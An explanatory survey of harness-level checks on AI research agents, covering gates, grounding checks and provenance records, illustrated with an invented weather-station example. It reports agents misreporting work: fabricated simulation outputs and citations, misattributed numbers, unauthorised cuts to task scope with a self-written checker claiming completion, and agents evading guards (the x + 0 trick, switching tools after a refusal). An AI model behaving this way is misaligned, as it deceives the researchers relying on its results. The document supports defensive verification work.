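# Checking the scientific work of AI agents without relying on their cooperation

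## What it means for a check not to depend on the model

Given a research question, a system built around a language model can now find the data, write and run the analysis code, fix the code when it crashes, and write up the numbers. The write-up usually reads well whether or not the numbers are right. Some write-ups contain results that no computation produced, and others contain results from code that ran without crashing but was wrong.

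Readers often have little to check such a write-up against. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

Asking the model to be careful, or to check its own work, takes little effort and sometimes helps, but if the run goes wrong, the check can fail too. Checks built into the ordinary software around the model run whether or not the model follows its instructions.

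### Agents, harnesses and artefacts

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an *agent* as a language model in a control loop. The agent receives a goal, uses tools, and continues until it decides that it has finished. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run this shell command" or "fetch this file". Ordinary software called the *harness* (many papers say "scaffold") carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. The harness also records the tool calls and determines what to accept at the end.

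An *artefact* is anything a run leaves behind that a person or program can inspect, such as code, data, logs, figures and tables. The final report is also an artefact, and the agent can write anything in it.

Many pipelines run the agent's code inside a container, an isolated part of a computer with its own files and installed programs. Every container starts from a *container image*, a packaged, fixed software environment. A second container started from the same image begins in the same state as the first did, without anything the agent left behind. The harness can stay outside the container, where the agent's commands should not reach.

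### An invented example: 24 weather stations

Suppose that an agent must report the mean warming trend of 24 weather stations. It has to download one temperature record per station, fit a straight line to each, and average the 24 slopes. The true answer is 0.20 °C per decade. The stations and all their numbers are invented, as are three ways for the job to go wrong:

- **Fault A.** Four downloads fail. The script fills the gaps with random series that resemble the other stations. The twenty real stations average 0.23, the made-up four happen to average the same, and the agent reports 0.23 for 24 stations.
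- **Fault B.** The same four downloads fail. The script drops them and averages the remaining twenty. The agent still reports 0.23 for 24 stations.
- **Fault C.** All 24 files arrive, but in degrees Fahrenheit, and the script reads them as Celsius. A slope in Fahrenheit is 1.8 times the slope in Celsius (the offset of 32 degrees has no effect on a slope), so the agent reports 0.36.

The four lost stations warmed by only 0.05 °C per decade on average, so losing them raises the mean. In all three cases the script finishes without an error message and the report contains a single number.

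Real agents have made mistakes of this sort. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins and left out the weighting for the share of land in each grid cell, without reporting the omission. Its figure was within a few per cent of the reference and would have passed a visual inspection. The script had even located the variable for cell area. In a session that the same researchers audited, an agent lost access to one configuration of a climate model and substituted another. It logged the change correctly, but the substitution changed what the set of models represented. The paper adds that archives are uneven in enforcing their metadata conventions, including those for units, and that an agent that assumes compliance will mishandle the exceptions without warning.

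### Four questions to ask of any check

A *compliance-independent check* is one that the agent cannot skip, whose evidence it cannot alter and whose standard it does not set. Four questions decide whether a given check qualifies:

1. Who starts it?
2. Who supplies the standard?
3. Who can alter the evidence?
4. Who can override the verdict?

Letting an agent ignore a verdict has the same effect as letting it skip the check. Under Afoud and Wu's definition of verification, the verdict must come from a component other than the one that produced the work, and a controller must enforce it rather than return it as advice. *IACDM* (2026), which sets out a method for software development with AI, describes code review and sign-off as social conventions that people waive, rush or declare satisfied. The method therefore puts its gates in a program outside the model.

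The answer to the third question depends on where one draws the *trust boundary*, the line between what the agent can change and what it cannot. For example, *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) places the agent's transcript, its narrative and its own report of completion on the untrusted side.

Five common safeguards give quite different answers.

| Safeguard | Who starts it | Who supplies the standard | Who can alter the evidence | Who can override the verdict |
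|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt saying "do not invent data" | Nobody | The user, as the model reads it | The agent | The agent |
| The agent's own unit tests | The agent | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| A validator the agent may choose to call | The agent | The developer | The agent, which chooses what to submit | The agent |
| A required field in a tool's type signature | The harness | The developer, for the form only | The agent, which writes the content | Nobody, for calls to that tool |
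| A gate run by the harness | The harness | The developer or user | Nobody in the run, if the records lie out of the agent's reach | The operator of the harness |

An instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it. In fault A, the model would have to connect "do not invent data" with the branch that handles a failed download while it is writing the download script. Prompts do change behaviour, often a good deal, but nobody can tell from the finished report whether the prompt worked in that run. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific agents, ranks the prompt as the weakest place to put a rule, because the platform's developers observed that the model restates the rule under pressure and then works around it. This observation comes from the developers' experience rather than a controlled test. *Auto-Alpha* (2026), which describes another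 research framework, acknowledges that its restrictions on editing the evaluator rest partly on prompts, and warns readers not to mistake these restrictions for a security sandbox.

**The agent's own tests.** A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with an expected value. When the agent writes both the code and the test, the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the expected value. A test that the station table has 24 rows passes under fault A because the random series fill the missing rows. Models also differ greatly in how often they write tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on 500 real software issues and let each model decide whether to write tests. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8% of all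 tasks, while MiniMax M2 wrote them in 98.6% and solved 61.0%. The test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check a condition.

The researchers then reran four models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. The agents started or stopped writing them, as requested, on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks. A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that agents ignored the prompt, since an agent that already writes tests cannot start. In that setting, writing more tests had little effect on the number of solved issues, which changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and no difference was statistically significant.

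**The optional validator.** Someone other than the agent sets the standard, such as a laboratory that provides a script to check each station file for its source and units. This is an improvement, but the agent may never call the script, may call it early and change the data afterwards, or may carry on after a failing result. A failing result may not stop the work even when the agent has no say in starting the check. For example, *Auto-Alpha* can run a separate audit on a finished candidate, but its promotion step does not require proof that every review check passed.

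A tool that records results can reject any call that lacks a value, a number of stations and a source. The agent then cannot skip these fields, but it can fill them with anything, as in fault B, where it enters 24. *Research-Native by Construction* reports a gate that required a numerical threshold for refuting a hypothesis. Given a historical topic with no measurable quantity, the model invented one, declaring that a 20-year gap would count as refutation. The developers conclude that "a gate that asks for a form produces the form".

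A field becomes stronger when code compares its content with something the agent did not write. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents for density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for calculating the properties of materials. Each guarded tool call must state its context and give a reason for every parameter. If experts have marked a parameter as sensitive, the call must also cite the earlier result that supplied its value, and code then confirms that this result exists and that the two values match. During development, an agent passed an unsupported value through the sum *x* + 0, which gave the value a valid record as a computed result without adding any support for it. The arithmetic tool now rejects expressions that return their input unchanged or trivially rescaled.

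Afoud and Wu use **gate** for a check written as ordinary program logic. A harness can run one at a fixed point. For instance, the platform in *Research-Native by Construction* does not start an experiment until a frozen plan exists. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), on agents that build checkers for automated reasoning software, does not count evidence that an agent produces about its own work. Before anyone integrates the work, a separate agent rebuilds everything from a clean state, runs every gate again and compares the resulting programs bit for bit with the originals. For the weather stations, a much simpler gate would do some good. The harness would count the successful downloads in its own log and stop if the count differed from the 24 in the report.

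A gate constrains an agent only on the routes it covers. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a run in which a tool correctly refused to freeze a manuscript, and the model then tried to get the same status through a different tool. If the gate itself breaks, it can *fail closed*, which stops the run and reports failure, or *fail open*, which lets the run continue. The guards in *DREAMS* fail open, so a technical fault inside a guard never blocks a run. This avoids losing long calculations to a trivial crash, but it lets some values through unchecked. An agent that can crash such a guard can override its verdict.

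### How well agents check themselves

Relying on prompts, self-written tests and optional validators would be less of a weakness if agents judged their own work well. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do. Ten models each attempted the 89 command-line tasks of the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark three times. Three language models, one of them also among the ten tested, read each log, found the first moment at which a complete solution existed, and noted whether the agent's next checks showed an error, no error or nothing usable. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands up to that moment in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official evaluator on the result, which gave them an outside verdict to compare with the agent's. The replay produced a valid label in 2,498 of 2,549 cases.

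The agents checked their work in 99.53% of the runs that reached a complete solution, although the harness's base prompt contained no instruction to do so. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors they caught.

For anyone who reads "all checks passed" in a report, the more important figure is that only 51.52% of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were correct. The figure is this low because many wrong solutions also passed. On average, about 32 of every 100 first solutions were correct, and about 29 of those passed, as did about 26 of the 68 wrong ones.

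Stronger models did not catch a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 detected 49.60% of its wrong solutions, while the far smaller Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.75% of its own, perhaps because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to spot. But the solutions GPT-5.5 passed were more often correct (64%, against 30% for Qwen3.5-9B), because it had fewer wrong solutions to miss.

Self-checking still helped. Average accuracy rose from 31.93% at the first complete solution to 57.34% at the end of the run, and the repairs account for much of that gain. The objection is to using self-checks as evidence that the work is correct. One limitation of the study is that language models did the labelling, and they matched human labels 77% to 87% of the time on 20 runs that people had reviewed. The study also used only one harness, and its tasks were general computing jobs, not research. Errors in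 research often leave nothing as visible as a failed compilation, so there is little reason to expect better figures there.

### Degrees of independence, and what independence does not buy

A check can be independent of the agent in some respects and not in others. Ding and colleagues rank the possible signals in eight tiers. Formal verifiers, which accept only valid proofs, are at the top, with executable tests and physical measurements below them. Human judgement, weak signals and a model's opinion are at the bottom.

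A second model used as a checker can be separate from the worker in name only. Afoud and Wu accept a fresh call to the same model, with restricted input, as a separate component, though they prefer a different model. In their pilot of 47 runs, the judge was the same model as the worker, at the same settings. They concluded that this satisfied the wording of their rule but not its purpose, because the judge shares the worker's blind spots.

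Gates written in code have a version of the same problem. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a gate can be entirely outside the agent's loop and still fail on the same cases as the agent, because models increasingly write the gates too, and those models may be from the same family as the agent. It proposes measuring this effect by having one model plant errors, testing them against gates written by that model and by another, and comparing how many errors each set of gates misses.

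A check can be completely independent of the model and still be wrong. Afoud and Wu write that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness", since a gate passes any error its rule does not cover. In their pilot, an agent submitted three dots as a placeholder for the answer, and all seven answer gates accepted it. This is a *false acceptance*. The opposite mistake, a *false rejection*, blocks good work. *Research-Native by Construction* describes an early rule that ended any run with fewer than five citations for its claims. An agent could satisfy the rule by scattering five identifiers through the text, while a focused short paper with three solid references would fail. Both standards were bad even though the agent had no control over them. Wang and colleagues state that their guard does not establish that a result is physically correct.

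The gate that counts downloads has the same limit. It stops faults A and B, because the log shows 20 successful downloads and the report gives 24 stations. It passes fault C, because in that run 24 files arrived and went into the average, and the script did compute 0.36. To catch the error, a check has to include some information about temperature units, or about how fast these stations could plausibly have warmed.

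## Fabricated results and silently wrong results

The download log happens to contain evidence of faults A and B, but not of fault C. A check needs to examine different evidence depending on how the result went wrong, so the failures that researchers have documented in agents' work are sorted here into five groups by how they occurred.

*Fabrication* means reporting a result that no recorded computation on the stated data produced. The word implies nothing about intent. A *silent error* is a wrong result from code that ran without any error message. To cover all five groups, the weather-station job needs two more invented faults:

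- **Fault D.** The fitting script crashes, and the agent writes 0.21 in the report anyway.
- **Fault E.** The report describes a straight line fitted to each record. The script only subtracts the first year's temperature from the last year's and divides by the number of decades.

| Failure | Weather-station version | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented value | Fault D | No computation leads to 0.21, which appears only in the report or as a constant typed into a script |
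| Synthetic data in place of missing data | Fault A | The download log, and the call to a random-number generator in the script |
| A simpler method in place of the stated one | Fault E | The code that ran, compared with the method in the report |
| Wrong code that runs without trouble | Fault C | Something from outside the run, such as a station whose trend in °C is already known |
| A real number attached to the wrong claim | Fault B | The record of which stations went into 0.23 |

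Invented values and synthetic data are plain fabrication, and wrong code produces a silently wrong result. Faults B and E are harder to classify because a real computation on real data produced the number, but the report misdescribes what the computation covered or how it worked.

### How a failed simulation becomes an invented file

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) recorded how agents come to invent output. Physicists at Peking University chose 30 published papers whose results depend on numerical simulation and reproduced the results themselves as a reference. An agent then received a paper and instructions, and had to write the code from scratch, run it in a container and save the numbers behind the figures as CSV files. The reference results entered the container only after the agent had finished.

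In several tasks, the agent wrote plausible simulation code that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. The agent then filled the CSV files using a simplified formula, values typed into the script or a curve fitted by hand, instead of looking for the cause. The files met the format requirements, so a check on format alone would have passed them.

One such task required the density matrix renormalization group, a method that finds the states of a chain of quantum particles by sweeping along the chain and refining a compressed description of it. The agent's program had all the expected parts, but the routine that should have done the sweeping only repeated the warm-up stage. The scripts that made the figure data did not use the simulation's results, and instead generated exponential decay curves from decay constants written into the code. The data in several key figures were wrong by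 orders of magnitude.

A search of the run's files would find these values, because the agent had saved them there. The fabrication is visible in the script that wrote those files, which takes no data from the simulation.

The instructions had explicitly forbidden hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest, based on their reading of the logs, that the agents drifted from early instructions over many rounds of coding and debugging. They did not test this explanation in an experiment.

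The scores show that an agent can deliver all the right files without correct code or accurate data. The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex running in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored 92% for delivering what the task asked for and 78% for understanding the method, but 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. No agent scored above 90% on all four measures in any task. A language model graded the work using the physicists' results and scoring rules. The study dates from March 2026, and the models it tested, which also included Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, are no longer current. It reports that agents fabricated results in several tasks but doesn't give a rate.

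Agents can fabricate citations as well as measurements. Kuznetsov and colleagues catalogued 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group runs on Earth-science archives. In some runs, the reference lists contained plausible DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) that did not appear in any source the agent had retrieved. The group's software now checks that every citation appears in the sources the agent demonstrably retrieved, and stops the run if one does not.

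### Substituted data, substituted methods and wrong code

During development, Kuznetsov and colleagues also saw a fault similar to Fault A, in which agents responded to a failed download by filling the variables with random numbers in a form that resembled model data. Their checkers now treat this as a hard stop too. They also recommend that archives send a machine-readable manifest with each delivery, listing what the agent requested, what it received and what the archive dropped, because a "successful" status doesn't prove that the agent received everything it requested. The catalogue comes from the group's own working records, so it shows that such faults happen but not how often.

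Substituting a simpler method can be harder to notice, because part of the output may be right. One task in the physics benchmark required a full Skyrme–Hartree–Fock calculation of atomic nuclei, in which each particle moves in a field created by the others. The program has to recalculate the field and the particles in turn until they agree. The agent instead solved the equation for a single particle in a fixed field. Qiu and colleagues found that the binding energies and radii came out reasonably well, so anyone who compared only the binding energies with known values would have accepted the run. But the energies of individual particles, which depend on the part the agent left out, were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV.

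Wrong code was the most widespread problem in that benchmark. Agents often described the right equations in their analysis but made a small mistake when programming them. In a task on ultrafast laser pulses, the code omitted a step that reorders frequencies before an inverse Fourier transform. This moved the centre of the pulse from zero to −500 femtoseconds, so the window that the paper plots contained almost nothing. In another task, a reversed inequality excluded the most important ionisation channels, which, like the missing step, is not the kind of error that stops a program.

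Some silent errors had obvious symptoms. In one task, a missing factor of *i*, the imaginary unit, turned a whole array into "not a number" values. In another, the scripts finished without producing any output. Agents almost never worked backwards from such a result to its cause. They rarely tried the code on a simple case with a known answer, which is how a physicist would usually start.

An analysis can also be wrong because it uses the wrong operation, even when every line of code and every input file is correct. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a pipeline that subtracted a reanalysis of past weather (a reconstruction that blends a model with observations) from a climate model's future temperatures and interpreted the difference as climate change. The difference also contains the climate model's bias. Researchers usually subtract the same model's simulation of the past instead, which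 largely cancels the bias. Both datasets were well documented and followed the archive's conventions, and only a review caught the problem.

The same researchers cite two results that suggest how common wrong numbers are. On TerraBench, a set of 403 tasks with Earth-system data, more than 84% of the agents' numerical results fell outside the tolerance, although the agents were much better at picking the right tool. In the river-basin evaluation described in the previous section, models that wrote their own code solved about 5% of seven hydrology tasks at the first attempt. The same models solved 82% when they could use only a catalogue of validated tools. Seven tasks are very few, but the large difference suggests that many of the errors arise in the code an agent writes on the spot.

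### Nine agents on fifteen open problems

The best source for rates from current models is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that asked agents to do research nobody had yet done. Ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, supplied fifteen of their papers, on subjects such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each paper, a scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up and stated the conditions a good one would have to meet.

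The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a task description that disclosed all these conditions. It had to submit a new paper with the code and logs behind it. There was no time limit, and six of the tasks came with eight high-end graphics processors. Agents often stopped before finishing, so the researchers relaunched them for up to five more rounds.

Nobody knows the right answer to an open problem, so the grading relies on a *rubric*, a list of narrow questions about the submission. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists then corrected them, making 112 edits. The questions belong to three gates:

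- **Integrity** concerns whether anyone can believe the submission, whatever it reports. Do the numbers in the paper trace to the logs? Does the code do what the paper describes?
- **Completeness** covers the files and records that the task required.
- **Sufficiency** covers the scientist's own conditions for success.

For each gate, the score *p* is the fraction of questions with a passing answer. Strict grading requires *p* = 1, and lenient grading requires *p* ≥ 0.9. A submission counts as valid only if it passes all three gates under strict grading.

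Nine agents each wrote fifteen papers. Of these 135 submissions, only 21 passed the integrity gate, and one of those, from GPT-6 Astra, was also complete. None passed the sufficiency gate, so none was valid.

| Agent | Integrity questions passed | Past the integrity gate (of 15) | Past it at 90% (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 |
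| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 |

Of the 114 submissions that failed on integrity, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. A submission could fail in more than one way. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones. The false statements were often close to the truth. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine, and a third described a term in the model that the final simulation never applied.

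An all-or-nothing gate makes the total look worse than the individual answers do. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the published verdicts and counted 2,376 answers to integrity questions, or about 18 per submission. About one in five of these answers failed. But the gate does not explain the result for the six weaker agents, since none of their 90 submissions reached even 90%.

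The newest models did much better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of its integrity questions and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%. Applying older rates to current models would therefore be a mistake. In MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark of machine-learning research, for example, roughly 80% of the coding agents' tasks contained fabricated or invalid results. But GPT-6 Astra, the best agent in the newer test, failed the integrity gate on four of fifteen papers, even though the task description specified exactly what the gate would cover.

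Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work, and in 21 it had reduced the scope of the task without permission. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from that script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. No later review caught the four missing runs. Taking the list from the original plan instead would have exposed the gap at once.

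### The judge is a language model, and also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra answered all the rubric questions. It read each submission four times, and a question counted as passed only if it passed in at least three readings. GPT-6 Astra also came first in the benchmark, which is a reason to check how much the verdicts depend on using it as the grader.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge with scientists who had each read three anonymous follow-ups to their own original paper and written down criticisms. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgements on whether a follow-up had met its goal, with about 83% of the major weaknesses that the rubric covered, and with 64% of the covered comments on scientific quality and impact. This supports the sufficiency verdicts, but it is much weaker evidence for the integrity gate, because none of the three questions put to the scientists involved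 comparing the numbers with the logs. Since the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, it mainly measures how often the judge overlooks a fault, not how often it fails good work.

Another test is whether the judge reaches the same verdict when it rereads a submission. Its integrity verdict changed between readings for 11 of the 135 submissions. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each judge the same 52 submissions four times, Astra gave the same integrity verdict every time for 87% of them and Claude for 69%. Claude was more consistent than Astra on individual questions, but when its answers changed, it was more often on a question that decided the outcome.

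Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the official prompt and rubric. It passed 12 of them on integrity, where the official judge had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30 verdicts, and most of the 30 submissions failed under both. Nobody resolved the disagreements by hand, so it is unknown which judge was more accurate. The figure of 21 out of 135 therefore depends on the choice of judge, and another judge might have produced a considerably higher one.

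The choice of judge is less likely to explain why OpenAI's agents did best, since Claude also found the fewest faults in their submissions, followed by those of Anthropic's agents and then the open-weight models. Claude was more lenient than the other judge, especially towards Anthropic's agents. This might be favouritism, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The two judges also ran in different harnesses, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the model.

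### Real numbers attached to the wrong claim

Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and looked for the source of each in the agent's own files. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the 211 reported results, 158 had a proper source and 53 did not. Only 6 of those 53 were missing from the files, and the other 47 appeared there as something other than what the paper reported. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers appear in the files as something else.

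One paper reported 0.045 as an error, but in the files that value was a standard deviation from a different run. Another reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method, but that was the baseline's result. An agent reported the result of a single random seed as an average over three. One paper said a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that one step had taken.

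The most obvious automatic check, searching the outputs for the reported value, usually misses such errors. In the labelled samples, this search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. A long run produces so many numbers that nearly any short decimal will match one of them. In a test with reported values altered slightly so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched a number in the outputs.

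They therefore built a checker that also compares words. Let *C* be the set of words around the number in the paper, and *E* the set of words attached to a matching entry in the files, such as a column heading or file name. The score of the match is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| · |*C*|),

where the bars count the words in a set. The score rises with the number of shared words, and falls if the entry carries a long, generic label. The checker then repeats the calculation for up to ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper does not report. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every decoy.

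One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the name half_chain_entropy_bits, so the match scored 0.38 and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker did not certify the result.

Human annotators found that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified were properly sourced. But it certified only about half of the properly sourced numbers in the sample, and an estimated third of those in the papers as a whole. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were also properly sourced, so a missing certificate is a reason to check the number but not evidence that the claim is false.

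Across 99 submissions, the checker certified on average 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers (from only four papers) and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, against 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was among those seven, at 14%, although the official judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the two assessments differ because the judge had only two or three questions per submission about the source of numbers. An agent that got its headline figures right could satisfy those questions even if its other numbers were hard to trace.

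They conclude that the typical failure in this benchmark is misattribution rather than invention. That is well supported for the numbers they examined, but their method cannot detect every kind of invention. It counts a result as properly sourced if a result file gives that value for that quantity, and the agent wrote the result files. Under fault A, a file would correctly list 0.23 as the mean trend of 24 stations, so the number would pass even though four of the series were random. The invented CSV files in the physics benchmark would also pass. The study also left out whole numbers, so it could not catch the "24" in fault B or the claim of ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

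### Why none of this requires an intention to deceive

An agent that has to deliver a file but can't get its simulation to run can type in made-up numbers, and nothing in its tools distinguishes a computed CSV file from a typed one. An agent whose code is wrong can also report wrong results without knowing it, because it receives no signal of the error. Claude Fable 5, for example, relied on its faulty completion checker. When an agent writes a paper from thousands of log entries with similar names, it can also copy a real number from the wrong entry. People do this too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point to statcheck, a program that recalculates published statistics, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it examined.

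Agents also disclose things a deceiver would hide. GPT-5.6 Sol reported in its paper that its new method missed an efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials.

None of this rules out intent in some cases. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite other experiments in which language models under pressure strategically misreported their own actions. They treat fabrication as an intentional act that calls for sanctions, and misattribution as a record-keeping problem that calls for better tools. But it is seldom clear from files and logs why an agent wrote a number. A value with no recorded source may have been invented, taken from the literature or produced by a calculation that the agent never saved. A gate that compares the report with the log works the same way whatever the reason.

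## Tracing every reported number to a recorded result

Comparing a report with the log can establish three different things about a number, each harder to show than the one before:

1. The value occurs somewhere in the output of a tool.
2. The value came from the computation that the report cites for it.
3. That computation is the right source for the claim.

Suppose the report states that 24 stations warmed by 0.23 °C per decade on average. Searching the outputs for 0.23 shows only whether the value occurs there. A program can trace the value to its source only if the sentence refers to one recorded calculation. Checking that the calculation supports the sentence also requires a record of which stations went in and what the script did with them.

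A *grounding check* tests whether a reported value appears in, or follows from, a recorded tool output. A *provenance record* shows which inputs, code and settings produced each value. The simplest grounding checks need only a log, but stronger ones usually need a provenance record, which the harness has to collect while the agent works.

### Searching the outputs for a value

*AgentTrustCI* (2026), a set of tests for agents written in Java, contains a very simple grounding check. A program joins all the tool results from a run into one string, then fails the agent's answer if any identifier, quotation or quantity in it is missing from that string. The program also looks for phrases such as "updated successfully", and fails the answer if the agent called no tool whose name suggests an update. Because the program only matches words, it makes mistakes. An answer can pass this second test when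 a tool with the right sort of name ran but updated nothing, and an agent that refuses to reveal a protected field can fail for mentioning the field's name.

Numbers cause trouble of their own. If the script printed 0.2286, a text search for "0.23" finds nothing, although the report rounded correctly. If some other output contains 10.234, the same search succeeds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, whose checker for misattributed numbers appeared in the previous section, compare values instead of text. An output value *u* matches a reported value *v* with *d* decimal places if

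|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10<sup>−*d*</sup>,

so 0.23 matches anything from 0.225 to 0.235. For percentages the program also tries 100*u*, which lets 8.04% match 0.0804.

Which files count as evidence matters more, because an agent that can write to the files being searched can supply both the claim and its confirmation. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), which describes a harness for agents that analyse financial markets, therefore excludes every file that the model wrote or edited, even one with the same contents as a file from the calculation engine. Such files are easy to include by accident. While labelling their data, Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed that their index of evidence included the rendered text of the agents' own papers, which contains every reported number, and they removed it.

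Excluding a research agent's files from the search isn't enough, because the agent also writes the code that produces the evidence. In fault D, where the agent wrote 0.21 after a crash, the search doesn't find that value and the report fails. But if the agent first runs a one-line script that prints 0.21, the harness records a genuine tool output containing that value, and the report passes.

### Linking a number to its source

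If the agent has to say where each number comes from, a program only has to search one place to check it. In *Vibe-Trading*, the agent submits a list of numerical declarations with its answer. Each one refers to a tool call, a field or a run, and the harness compares the number with the value it finds there. If the agent calculated the number from others, the harness checks that the expression gives the reported result and that admissible evidence exists for every number in it. In a report on the weather stations, for example, the agent might state that losing four stations raised the mean by 0.03. Its declaration would then contain 0.23 − 0.20, with a source for each value. The harness covers only the numerical forms its rules support, and it does not guarantee that a unit or a financial interpretation is right.

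Such references form a *provenance graph*, in which each result is a point and arrows connect it to the results it came from. Scientists used these graphs long before there were language-model agents. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) mentions two established tools: PROV, a general model for describing provenance, and AiiDA, which records the dependencies between computations.

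In an ordinary workflow, a person usually lays out the possible steps in advance, but an agent chooses each step as it goes, and a graph of files and calculations doesn't explain the choice. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) therefore argues that the record should include the model's version, the exact input it received, the rule for turning its output into a decision, and the action that followed. For fault B, this record would let an auditor check whether the agent had received the four download errors before it wrote "24 stations".

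Ding and colleagues note that software for recording all this exists, but that developers rely on the agent to produce the record and reconcile it with the report, which agents rarely do unprompted. Explicit instructions have a limited effect. Lee and colleagues told all nine agents in their benchmark that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry, but numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence were still among the most common reasons for failing the integrity check.

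*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant whose surrounding software logs every tool call and links each step to the files it used. A link is labeled "observed" if the tool itself names the file it reads or writes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) generalizes this label into a category, the *origin* of a link, because an auditor has more reason to trust a link that software observed than one that somebody inferred afterwards.

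The recorder doesn't fingerprint files above 512 megabytes, but it marks them as not fingerprinted. It keeps at most 200 file links per step and records how many it dropped. Without this information, an auditor could not tell a gap in the recording from a reported number with no source.

### Records that only a tool can create

The University of Michigan's web page *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, about the DREAMS agents for materials simulation, describes a design that combines these ideas. The page presents the design as under development and not part of the published paper by Wang and colleagues. An early version of DREAMS without these guards invented final results and inputs, did arithmetic within the model rather than with a tool, reported success after a tool had failed, and reused values that were no longer valid.

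The design works as follows:

1. The agent calls a tool, with the context and reasons that every guarded call requires.
2. The tool runs, and the software stores the result as a record. Only a tool call can create one. The record contains the tool's name, its settings, the resulting value, a description, the agent's stated context and reasons, and references to the *parent* records from which the result derives.
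3. The software returns a unique reference. The agent has no other way to cite the result later.
4. The parent references connect the records into a graph, so that a reader can trace a reported value back to the simulations behind it.
5. For each sensitive parameter, code tests whether the record that the agent cites exists and whether the two values are equal.
6. Every number claimed in the final report must carry a reference as well. A supervisor decides in advance which results the report must include, so the agent cannot quietly omit an awkward one.

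For example, many simulations of this kind have an energy cutoff, which sets how finely the program represents the electrons. A higher cutoff is more accurate but slower, so researchers raise it until the result stops changing. Suppose this test gives a cutoff of 60 units. To start the main calculation, the agent has to cite the record of that test. The agent cannot proceed if it gives no reference, cites a record that doesn't exist, or enters 40 while citing the record that contains 60.

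When a number comes from a long raw output file, the agent has to extract it with a tool that requires the surrounding snippet of text and checks the number against it. Other guarded tools do the arithmetic, so the agent doesn't need to round or add numbers itself.

An agent cannot pass both the existence test and the equality test with an invented reference, as stated on the page, but it can pass both by citing a real record that is the wrong one. If a test of some other setting also happened to end at 60, for example, the agent could cite it for the energy cutoff. In a similar example on the page, an agent justifies the density of a sampling grid with the result of an energy-cutoff test. To catch these cases, a second model, which the developers tried on 145 constructed cases, judges whether the cited source makes sense.

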